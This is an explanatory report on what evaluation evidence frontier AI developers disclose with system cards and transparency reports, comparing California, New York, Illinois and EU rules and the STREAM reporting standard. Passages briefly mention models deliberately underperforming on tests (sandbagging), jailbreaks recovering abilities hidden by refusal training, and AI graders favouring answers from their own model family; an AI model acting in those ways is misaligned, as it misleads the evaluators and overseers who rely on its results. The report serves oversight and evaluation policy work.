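# What evaluation data frontier AI developers should disclose with impact assessments

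## What an impact assessment is and what evidence lies behind it

An impact assessment is a document in which an AI developer states what serious harm its model could cause and gives evidence for that judgment. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish one with most major releases. The usual concerns are that a model could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with hacking, or that its developer could lose control of it. Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers publish a conclusion and some average scores, but mostly keep the questions, answers and grading private.

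### The documents and their names

This report uses "impact assessment" as a convenient label for documents that go by other names. California's frontier AI law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) does not contain the phrase and uses "transparency report" instead, as do the disclosure rules in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents frontier developers, calls the testing behind these documents a "Frontier Capability Assessment" in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) does list "impact assessments" among the records a developer could hand over, but only in passing.

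The most familiar kind of impact assessment is the system card, which a developer writes for the public and normally releases with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* covers how the company trained the model, evaluated its capabilities and strengthened its safety. Google's equivalent, the model card, is deliberately less detailed. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as "essential information" on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Google puts the detail in a technical report that it publishes once per model family.

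California and New York law requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the day it releases a new model. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card with the same contents meets the requirement. In the European Union's code of practice, a "model report" is a document that developers send to a regulator, the AI Office. A risk report sets out the full argument about risk, covering the threat, the safeguards and the danger that remains, and a developer may write one on a schedule instead of for a launch.

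The developer writes every impact assessment and usually evaluates the model too. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complains, in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". This is a reason to ask what a reader could check without taking the developer's word.

### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a computer can usually run it unattended. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a common example, contains questions on knowledge that could matter to someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Benchmarks are quick to run and allow comparison between models. But the Frontier Model Forum concedes that they often relate only indirectly to real-world risk, that developers seldom examine their validity closely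 enough, and that different companies run and score the same benchmark differently.

In expert red-teaming, a specialist such as a virologist or security researcher tries to get dangerous help from the model and judges how good that help is. There may be no answer key, so the evidence consists of the conversations and the expert's opinion of them.

A human uplift study is a controlled trial in which researchers give two groups of novices a demanding task, such as a harmless stand-in for part of a weapons protocol. Only one group can use the model, and the difference between the groups' success rates is the "uplift". Such a study comes closer to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm, but it requires recruiting participants and waiting for them to finish.

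Agent tasks test what a model can do on its own. The developer places the model in a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The developer then sets it a job, such as fixing a fault in a real software project, breaking into a practice computer system or making an algorithm run faster. Evaluators often compare the result with what human experts achieve on the same job.

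Safeguard tests measure whether the model's refusals, filters and monitoring withstand someone determined to get past them, so these protections must be on during the test. Because capability evaluations often require turning them off, some developers keep what the Frontier Model Forum calls "low-refusal models", versions with fewer safety restrictions that exist only for testing.

None of these tests yields a verdict by itself. The Forum describes three common ways of getting from results to a conclusion:

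- The developer shows that the new model scores consistently lower than an older one already judged safe to release. This works only if the earlier judgement was right and both models sat the test under the same conditions.
- Experts name a "bottleneck", a step that now stops most would-be attackers, and the developer shows that the model cannot get anyone past it. If the experts picked the wrong step, a model can fail the test and still be of use to an attacker.
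- The developer simulates a large part of the attack from end to end and measures how much the model helps. This requires fewer assumptions about which step matters, though the simulation still has to resemble the real thing.

### From the conclusion down to the test items

OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that the models "do not reach the High threshold" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, made that determination after reviewing the results. A conclusion like this rests on a lot of evidence, and the easiest way to see how much each part is worth is to work through one example. The example below, including its numbers, is fictional.

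| Layer | What it holds in the fictional case |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | "The model does not reach the biology threshold." |
| Threshold | The model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. The developer rules this out if the model scores below human experts. |
| Aggregate score | Model 54%, experts 60%. |
| Method | 200 questions about faults in laboratory work, five runs per question, no internet access. The developer tested the release version, with its safety training in place. |
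| Item-level results | A mark of right or wrong for each of the 1,000 runs, with the topic of each question. |
| Transcripts | The full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions in each run. |
| Test items and code | The questions, the answer key and the script that grades the answers. |

A reader who sees only the conclusion can do little more than decide whether to believe the developer. The threshold makes clear what the claim means. It also shows that the developer has decided a model weaker than experts is not dangerous in a novice's hands. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as one accepted approach and states its underlying assumption, that risk becomes unacceptable only as capability nears expert level. A reader who thinks a half-competent assistant is dangerous enough will reject the conclusion before seeing any data.

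The model fell six points short, but the score doesn't show whether the test measures what the threshold describes. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who examined the multiple-choice biology tests used to assess an earlier OpenAI model and wrote, "I can't tell if o1-preview meets OpenAI's definition of 'high risk.'" The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

According to the description of the method, the fictional developer tested a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Such training can hide abilities that even attackers with few resources could recover through jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) or a little further training. The model also had no internet access, which may have lowered the result further. The 54% figure is therefore probably too low, but the description doesn't show by how much.

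Item-level results allow two further checks. One concerns chance. If the 200 questions are a sample of all those the developer might have asked, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is roughly 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / n), where n is the number of independent results. Were all 1,000 runs independent, the margin would be about 3 points. Were the five runs on each question always to agree, there would in effect be only 200 results, and the margin would be about 7. The experts' 60% lies outside the first range and inside the second, and nobody can tell from the average alone which is nearer the truth. (The experts' score has a margin of its own, which makes matters worse.)

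The other check is for patterns. Suppose 60 of the questions deal with the mistakes that most often cause novices to fail. The model gets 225 of its 300 runs right on those, or 75%, and 315 of 700 right on the rest, or 45%. The total is still 540 out of 1,000, or 54%. If the experts scored 60% on both groups, the model did worse than them overall but better on the questions most relevant to the threshold, which the overall scores alone would not show.

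Marks do not show why a run failed. The transcripts of the 460 failures might show that the model declined to answer in 100 of them. Those runs are evidence about its safeguards but provide little evidence about its knowledge. Without them, the score is 540 out of 900, or 60%, level with the experts. That figure assumes the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. If it had answered all 100 correctly, the score would have been 64%. Transcripts may also help readers spot deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, though refusals are much easier to recognise.

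The last faults are visible only in the test items and the code. Suppose the grading script reads only the first 200 words of each answer and so marks 30 correct answers wrong. Correcting the error raises the count to 570 out of 900, or 63%, which puts the model ahead of the experts. The score could also overstate the model's ability if some of the questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination, because the model could have recited the answers.

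Averages are not a problem in themselves, and this case has more faults than most evaluations would. In a sound evaluation, the lower layers would confirm the conclusion. But a reader who sees only the average cannot tell a sound evaluation from a faulty one, and the developer may not be able to either if nobody there has read the transcripts. Other kinds of evaluation also have layers. An uplift study rests on records of what its participants did, and red-teaming rests on notes and conversations.

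### From model cards to the disputes of 2025

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the oldest of these documents, the model card, in 2019. It was to be a short sheet accompanying a trained model that described its intended uses and measured performance, including how performance differed between groups of people. Developers later extended the format to cover dangerous capabilities.

In July 2023 Google and other leading companies agreed at the White House to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the terms, under which the reports were to include the results of adversarial testing and the safety evaluations conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". In Seoul in May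 2024 companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their safety commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still to share details too sensitive for the public with their home governments. Neither text, as quoted, specifies how much of the evidence a report has to contain.

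The promises were tested in spring 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March with no safety report. A spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google published it by mid-April, weeks after the model, and *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that one AI governance expert found it "meager". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Some argued that Google had not strictly broken its word, because the White House text set no deadline. Transformer responded that for several weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That summer, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, of a breach of trust. Google DeepMind replied, in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind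 of breach of trust* (2025), that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among the outside bodies that had tested the model.

Those disputes were about whether a report existed and when it came out. Laws now address much of this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and empowering government to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. But California's and New York's rules on transparency reports require summaries, and the fictional biology test shows how much a truthful summary can leave out.

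Kolt and colleagues would go further for selected recipients. They propose giving the results of safety evaluations, with documentation that includes the "underlying code and data", to governments, independent experts and developers that share information themselves. Only governments would receive details of how a company trains its models. The general public would receive none of this. That may be too restrictive, since outsiders with no official standing have found real weaknesses in published evaluations. But full publication is risky, because a good set of questions about making weapons is useful to someone who wants to make them. Disclosure therefore has to differ by layer, with some layers open to everyone, some open only to regulators or outside evaluators, and some kept inside the company.

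## What the law requires developers to publish or give to regulators

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish summaries of their evaluations, but not test items, item-level results or transcripts. The European Union's rules require more detail, including samples of the model's test outputs, but those samples go to a regulator and the public gets a much shorter summary. New York's legislature passed a requirement to keep test records that others could use to repeat the tests, but repealed it before it took effect.

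### California: a summary of results

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

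The Act's disclosure duties cover only "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Act does not require developers to publish anything about their tests for other harms, such as effects on users' mental health.

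Large developers have to publish two documents. The first is a framework, a standing document that describes how the company sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards and uses third parties. The company must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The second is the transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add "summaries of all of the following":

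- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework

The word "summaries" applies to everything on the list, so the developer has to provide only a summary of the results. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. In the fictional biology test, the developer could probably comply by writing that it had tested the model on questions about faults in laboratory work, that the model scored below human experts, and that no outside evaluator took part. It wouldn't have to disclose the 54% score, the number of questions, or the fact that the model's safety training was on during the test.

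Lawmakers knew that SB 53 would set no particular standards for the disclosures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, describes this as a "very light-touch approach". Companies need only explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Act encourages them to match or exceed industry best practice but doesn't require it.

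An earlier version of the bill was stronger. According to the committee, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed assessments of models that developers use internally from the public disclosure requirements.

#### Models in internal use

That last change left a separate channel for internal use. SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore use a powerful model in its own research for months without publishing a transparency report.

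A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature's stated reason was that these assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety.

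So the regulator learns about some risks that the public does not but, like the public, receives only a summary of them. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's reason for secrecy. If confidentiality removes most of the danger of disclosure, the regulator could safely receive more detail in confidence.

#### Misleading statements

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about its compliance with its own framework. Neither ban covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

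This is the main legal check on what a summary contains, and it works best against a company that knows its claim is wrong. If the fictional developer had read the transcripts, seen that refusals lowered the score, and still reported that the model knew less than experts, that could well be a violation. If nobody at the company had read the transcripts, the same claim might count as an honest and reasonable mistake. The exception for such mistakes is fair, since evaluation is difficult and the methods are immature. But it gives developers little reason to look for faults in a reassuring result, unless a court would consider it unreasonable not to look.

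#### Redaction

A developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This rule is sensible in principle because it lets readers see that something is missing and roughly why. However, it applies only to material that a developer removes from a document. It does not cover evidence that was never included, and a summary leaves out most of the evidence.

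The redaction rule applies only to information that a developer writes in a report and then removes. Suppose the fictional developer drafts a report stating that the model scored 54% on 200 questions and listing the laboratory techniques they covered. If it blacks out the list, it must explain the redaction and keep the original. But if it had written from the start only that the model "scored below experts", the rule wouldn't require it to explain the missing details or keep the test records.

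SB 53 also gives no agency a right to read the unredacted text on request. The five-year rule preserves evidence for a later investigation or lawsuit, but doesn't by itself require developers to show it to anyone.

#### Enforcement

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and depends on severity. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes a misleading statement breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

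Large developers are also liable if they fail to comply with their own frameworks, so the law can enforce commitments beyond the disclosures it lists. If a company promises in its framework to publish the number of attempts per question, or to test a version of the model without refusals, that voluntary practice becomes enforceable. Companies can avoid this liability by making fewer or weaker commitments in their frameworks.

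Regulators can also get evidence from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General or a federal authority, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation. These staff have often seen the transcripts. The law doesn't protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the committee.

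The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed, so a law that produces more evidence helps with both problems. The report acknowledges that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and must strengthen the state's "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". It calls the approach "trust but verify", but for evaluations the statute relies much more on trust than on verification. The law provides for incident reports, whistleblower protections and the power to sue, but it doesn't give the state routine access to the data behind a claim that a model is safe.

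### New York: the lost duty to keep test records

New York amended its RAISE Act after the governor signed it, so descriptions of the original version can mislead readers about the law that companies will have to follow. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it on December 19 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

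The first version of New York's RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required large developers to record the specific tests and results they used in any required assessment of a model. The records had to give "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep them for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

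To repeat the fictional biology test, an outsider would need much more than a summary. They would need the 200 questions or a way to produce equivalent ones, the answer key, the grading script, the number of runs and the model's settings. With those, an investigator could have found that the script read only the first 200 words of each answer.

However, the bill required developers to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", and did not require them to publish it or send it to anyone. The bill referred to replicating the procedure, so it is unclear whether a company would have had to keep every transcript. An outsider trying to replicate the procedure would also have needed access to the model, which the bill did not provide.

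The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The new article no longer requires developers to keep test records. It instead requires them to keep, for five years, the unredacted version of anything they redact, as in California.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
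|---|---|---|
| Test records | Keep enough detail for others to replicate the procedure | No such duty |
| Published for each model | No report of results | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Published policy | Safety protocol, with redactions | Frontier AI framework, with redactions |
| State's access to the policy | Full text on request, except what federal law requires the developer to redact | No right to the unredacted text |
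| False statements | Ban on knowingly false or materially misleading statements and omissions | Ban on materially false or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amendment requires companies to publish a summary of results when they release a model, which the 2025 version did not. But it removed the requirement to keep the records that would let somebody check such a summary. The usual reasons for secrecy make this repeal difficult to explain, because records kept privately expose no trade secrets and don't help attackers. The work of keeping good records may be part of the reason, and such records can also be awkward for a company in court.

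New York could still reintroduce the duty in another form. The new article creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets that office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The examples in the text include providing information after safety incidents and sending frameworks to the office. They don't include test records, but the list is explicitly open-ended. California's SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power over the content of transparency reports.

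The New York office will also receive confidential summaries about internal use, normally every three months. A developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it can specify a reasonable one itself. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, including the state's Attorney General.

### Illinois: access for auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies it as the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines catastrophic risk essentially as California and New York do.

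The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier (engrossed) version of the text, sets out the details of the audit. A large frontier developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's outcome.

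The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may impose security rules, including bans on copying or removing documents, limits on note-taking, and a requirement that the auditor read everything on its premises.

This is the strongest access provision in the three state laws, but the audit covers only compliance with the Act, including whether the developer followed its own framework. It doesn't cover whether the developer's conclusion about a model is right.

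In the fictional case, if the framework committed the company to testing a version of the model without safety training, an auditor could examine the test records, discover that the company had used the release version, and report a deviation. Without that commitment, the auditor could certify compliance even though the score was still too low. The engrossed bill also does not name item-level results or transcripts among the materials an auditor may see, so the auditor would have to argue that they were "reasonably necessary".

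The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and explain the methodology and "the nature of the information reviewed". The public could learn from that last item whether the auditor had looked at test records or only at written policies.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the engrossed bill exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that either might receive one. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed,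 plus five years.

Illinois therefore lets a private auditor, whom the company selects and pays, see more than the state does. This arrangement is common in financial auditing, and its advantage is that the state needs neither secure storage nor a staff of AI specialists. But the Act gives a regulator that doubts an audit no express power to see what the company removed from it.

The engrossed bill also required transparency-report summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format would make it easier to compare companies or follow one company over time, but it would not by itself make claims verifiable, since it adds no underlying data.

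Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's summary, lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

### California's later rules for auditors

California addressed audits again in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under one of the laws, an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm, which gives companies some reason to commission one anyway.

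An audit report must contain the auditor's results and "supporting documentation". The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, twice as long as SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted information. If an auditor obtained item-level results to support its findings, it would presumably have to keep those too.

This applies only to audits of the controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. It does not seem to cover outside groups that test a model out of scientific interest, or a company's own evaluations. Mandatory registration of auditors was due to begin on January 1, 2029, but an executive order Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18 brought some deadlines under the two laws forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing state-credentialed auditors inside frontier companies. Auditors working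 on site could see far more evidence than any report contains, though the order doesn't yet settle what they would be allowed to see.

### The federal government: voluntary tests under unpublished terms

At the signing, Newsom also called for "robust, national regulations" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The federal government has not published its voluntary testing framework for frontier models, which has led to a dispute under the freedom-of-information law.

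Secrecy has some justification. Some tests draw on classified knowledge of weapons. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker who saw them could learn which dangers most worry the government. Participation is voluntary, so companies might withdraw if they thought whatever they shared would become public.

These arguments are much stronger for the test material than for the framework. The framework could set out which models the government tests, what access it receives, how long testing lasts and who learns the results, without including any questions about weapons. Without those details, readers learn little from the statement that "the government tested this model", which could refer to weeks of work with a version that doesn't refuse requests or to a few days with the public product.

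The federal freedom-of-information law already allows for this distinction. It exempts properly classified information and confidential commercial information, but an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. An agency could best justify withholding the entire framework by showing that its rules can't reasonably be separated from its sensitive details. That seems unlikely for a document about procedure, although outsiders can't rule it out.

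Federal secrecy could also limit what developers disclose under state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a testing agreement is such a contract and forbids the developer to reveal the results, the developer could argue that it may leave them out of its California report. In most cases developers would not need these exceptions, because SB 53 requires them to publish only a summary, which already leaves room to omit a federal tester's findings.

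### The European Union: a detailed report for the regulator

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find.

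The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Developers may sign the code and use it to demonstrate compliance, or decline and demonstrate compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model reaches the market.

Measure 7.3 of that chapter requires the developer to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The developer must also describe how it ran each evaluation, what the tasks were, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must compare the scores with human baselines where these exist. In the fictional biology test, the AI Office would receive the 54% and the 60% and learn that the model's safety training was in place. The description alone would give the Office good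 reason to distrust the conclusion.

The same measure requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample could be a question with the model's answer or, in an agent task, the full record of what the model did. The developer must also include any record that is important for understanding a risk. The AI Office can then request more samples.

This is the only rule in any of these regimes that routinely gives a regulator transcripts. Whether five samples would reveal a problem depends on how common it is. The fictional model refused in 100 of its 1,000 runs, so the chance that five random samples include at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The grading script marked 30 correct answers as wrong, so the chance of drawing at least one of those is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, the AI Office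 would need 29 samples for the refusals and 99 for the grading errors.

Even then, a regulator could recognise a grading error only if it knew the answer's grade, and the measure mentions inputs and outputs but not grades. Five samples are better suited to agent tasks, where a single record may run to hundreds of steps and show clearly that a tool was broken or the model stopped early.

Requiring the five examples to be random also keeps a developer from choosing flattering ones, as companies tend to do in public documents. But the developer draws the sample, and the AI Office can't confirm that the draw was random without seeing the rest. Its ability to request more is a partial remedy, because a company that cherry-picked its first five would risk exposure if the next hundred looked different.

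Measure 7.4 adds any available reports by independent external evaluators, subject to existing duties of confidentiality. SB 53 requires only a summary of the extent to which such evaluators were involved. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require the developer to make.

Developers must disclose far less to the public. Under Measure 10.2, a developer publishes a summarised version of its framework and Model Report only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must contain high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The sampling rule does not apply to the published summary. The European public may therefore learn no more than the Californian public,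 and the necessity condition could be read to allow developers to publish less.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand the documentation a developer has drawn up under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This power is broad enough to cover item-level results and grading code, and it applies whether or not the developer signed the code of practice. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

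A developer that ignores a request, or responds with incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million. California could fine the same company at most $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to influence a decision about a major release.

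### Which layers each regime reaches

The table compares these duties with the layers of evidence in the fictional biology test. "If necessary" means an Illinois auditor may see the material where it is reasonably necessary for the audit.

| Layer | Public in California, New York and Illinois | Illinois auditor | EU AI Office | Public in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Summary | Yes | Yes | High-level description |
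| Threshold | Described in the framework | Yes | Yes | Summary of the framework |
| Aggregate score | Summary of results, with no figure specified | If necessary | Yes | Not specified |
| Method | General approach in the framework | If necessary | Yes, for each evaluation | Not specified |
| Item-level results | No | If necessary | On demand | No |
| Transcripts | No | If necessary | At least five random samples per evaluation, and more on request | No |
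| Test items and code | No | If necessary | Description of the tasks, and the rest on demand | No |

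## Which test methods a report must describe

California, New York and Illinois let developers describe their test methods in general terms. The EU requires a fuller account, but it goes to a regulator. A score means little to readers who don't know how the developer produced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure chemical and biological capabilities, sets out the facts those readers need. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies advised on it.

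### How STREAM works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance, and interpretation of results. Elicitation is the effort a developer makes to get a model's best performance.

Each criterion has a "minimum" and a longer list of details for "full credit". A developer earns nothing if it omits any part of the minimum, half a point if it reports all of the minimum, and a full point if it also reports all or most of the rest. For the criterion on model versions, for example, the minimum is to state whether the tested version was identical to the released one and which safeguards the tested version had. If the versions differed, full credit also requires an estimate of the difference in their capabilities.

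Scorers apply the first five groups to each benchmark separately and the last group once to the whole report. They count only what the report itself contains, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. For example, a developer that uses a public benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if an independent body has seen them and provides an attestation.

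Scoring still takes judgement. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), two analysts graded most benchmarks independently. All three authors then discussed each grade, voted on the few disagreements they couldn't resolve, and invited the companies to object before finalising the results.

McCaslin and colleagues consider any report that scores below the full 28 points on STREAM insufficient for independent scrutiny. But the total is a crude guide because each criterion is worth the same, so STREAM is more useful as a checklist than as a score. For example, a developer loses as many points for omitting a forecast of the model's future performance as for failing to mention that safeguards were on during testing, though only the second omission is likely to reverse a conclusion.

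The marks also measure only how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. Suppose the developer in the fictional biology test stated that it tested the release version with safety training on, that the model refused 100 times in 1,000 runs, and why it didn't try to get around the refusals. It could earn full credit for its account of safeguards. The 54% score would still be too low, but readers would know why. A careful test described in one sentence would earn almost nothing. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

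### What the test is meant to show

Under the threat relevance criterion, a developer must name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI ability that would help. For full credit, the developer must also explain why the test suitably measures that ability and what the test's limitations are. Without these details, readers could take a test of textbook knowledge as evidence about practical laboratory work, or fail to notice that the developer considered only one kind of attacker.

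One of the example entries in STREAM describes a small group of attackers with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science education. The test consists of questions on laboratory troubleshooting, a step that the developer's consultants believe requires specialised knowledge. Without seeing any of the questions, a critic could argue that the test reveals little about attackers with more money or better training.

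The developer must also state how strong the evidence is and, for full credit, which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. A score too high to rule out an ability is often not enough to rule it in. In another invented entry, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the ability and calls for more testing. Without this explanation, a reader who sees a score of 65% can't tell whether the developer found a dangerous ability or used a test too easy to establish one.

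Finally, the developer must give one sample question with an answer and, for full credit, state whether it is typical. A sample can show more about a test's difficulty than a paragraph of description. Safety is not much of an obstacle, since the example in STREAM still shows how complex the task is with the pathogen, gene and protocol steps blacked out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) also recommends giving one example question per benchmark and removing hazardous details, such as the name of a virus.

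### Questions, answer keys and graders

A developer must report how many questions it used and, if it ran only part of a longer test, how it chose them. If it ran only the 50 hardest of 200 questions, the model would get a low score that looked reassuring.

The answer format can matter just as much. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, created the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version with one correct choice per question, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct choice. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement, though the two versions also had slightly different sets of questions. OpenAI was not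 ignoring SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio hadn't yet published it when OpenAI's report came out.

The developer must also explain who wrote the answer key or grading rules and, for full credit, whether anyone checked them. Rules that are too strict can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses different units, while rules that are too loose give credit for guesses.

If people grade the answers, readers need to know the graders' qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If another AI model grades them, the developer must name that model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader. An unchecked grader can shift the whole result. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, and the grader fails a share *a* of the correct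 answers and passes a share *b* of the wrong ones. The reported score is then:

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

If *p* is 60%, *a* is 10% and *b* is zero, the reported score is 54%. A grader that wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers could therefore make a model that matches the experts look six points worse.

Automated graders are sometimes too generous as well. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from models in their own family and scored them more favourably. In a test for dangerous abilities, generous grading makes the model look more dangerous, so harsh grading is the greater worry.

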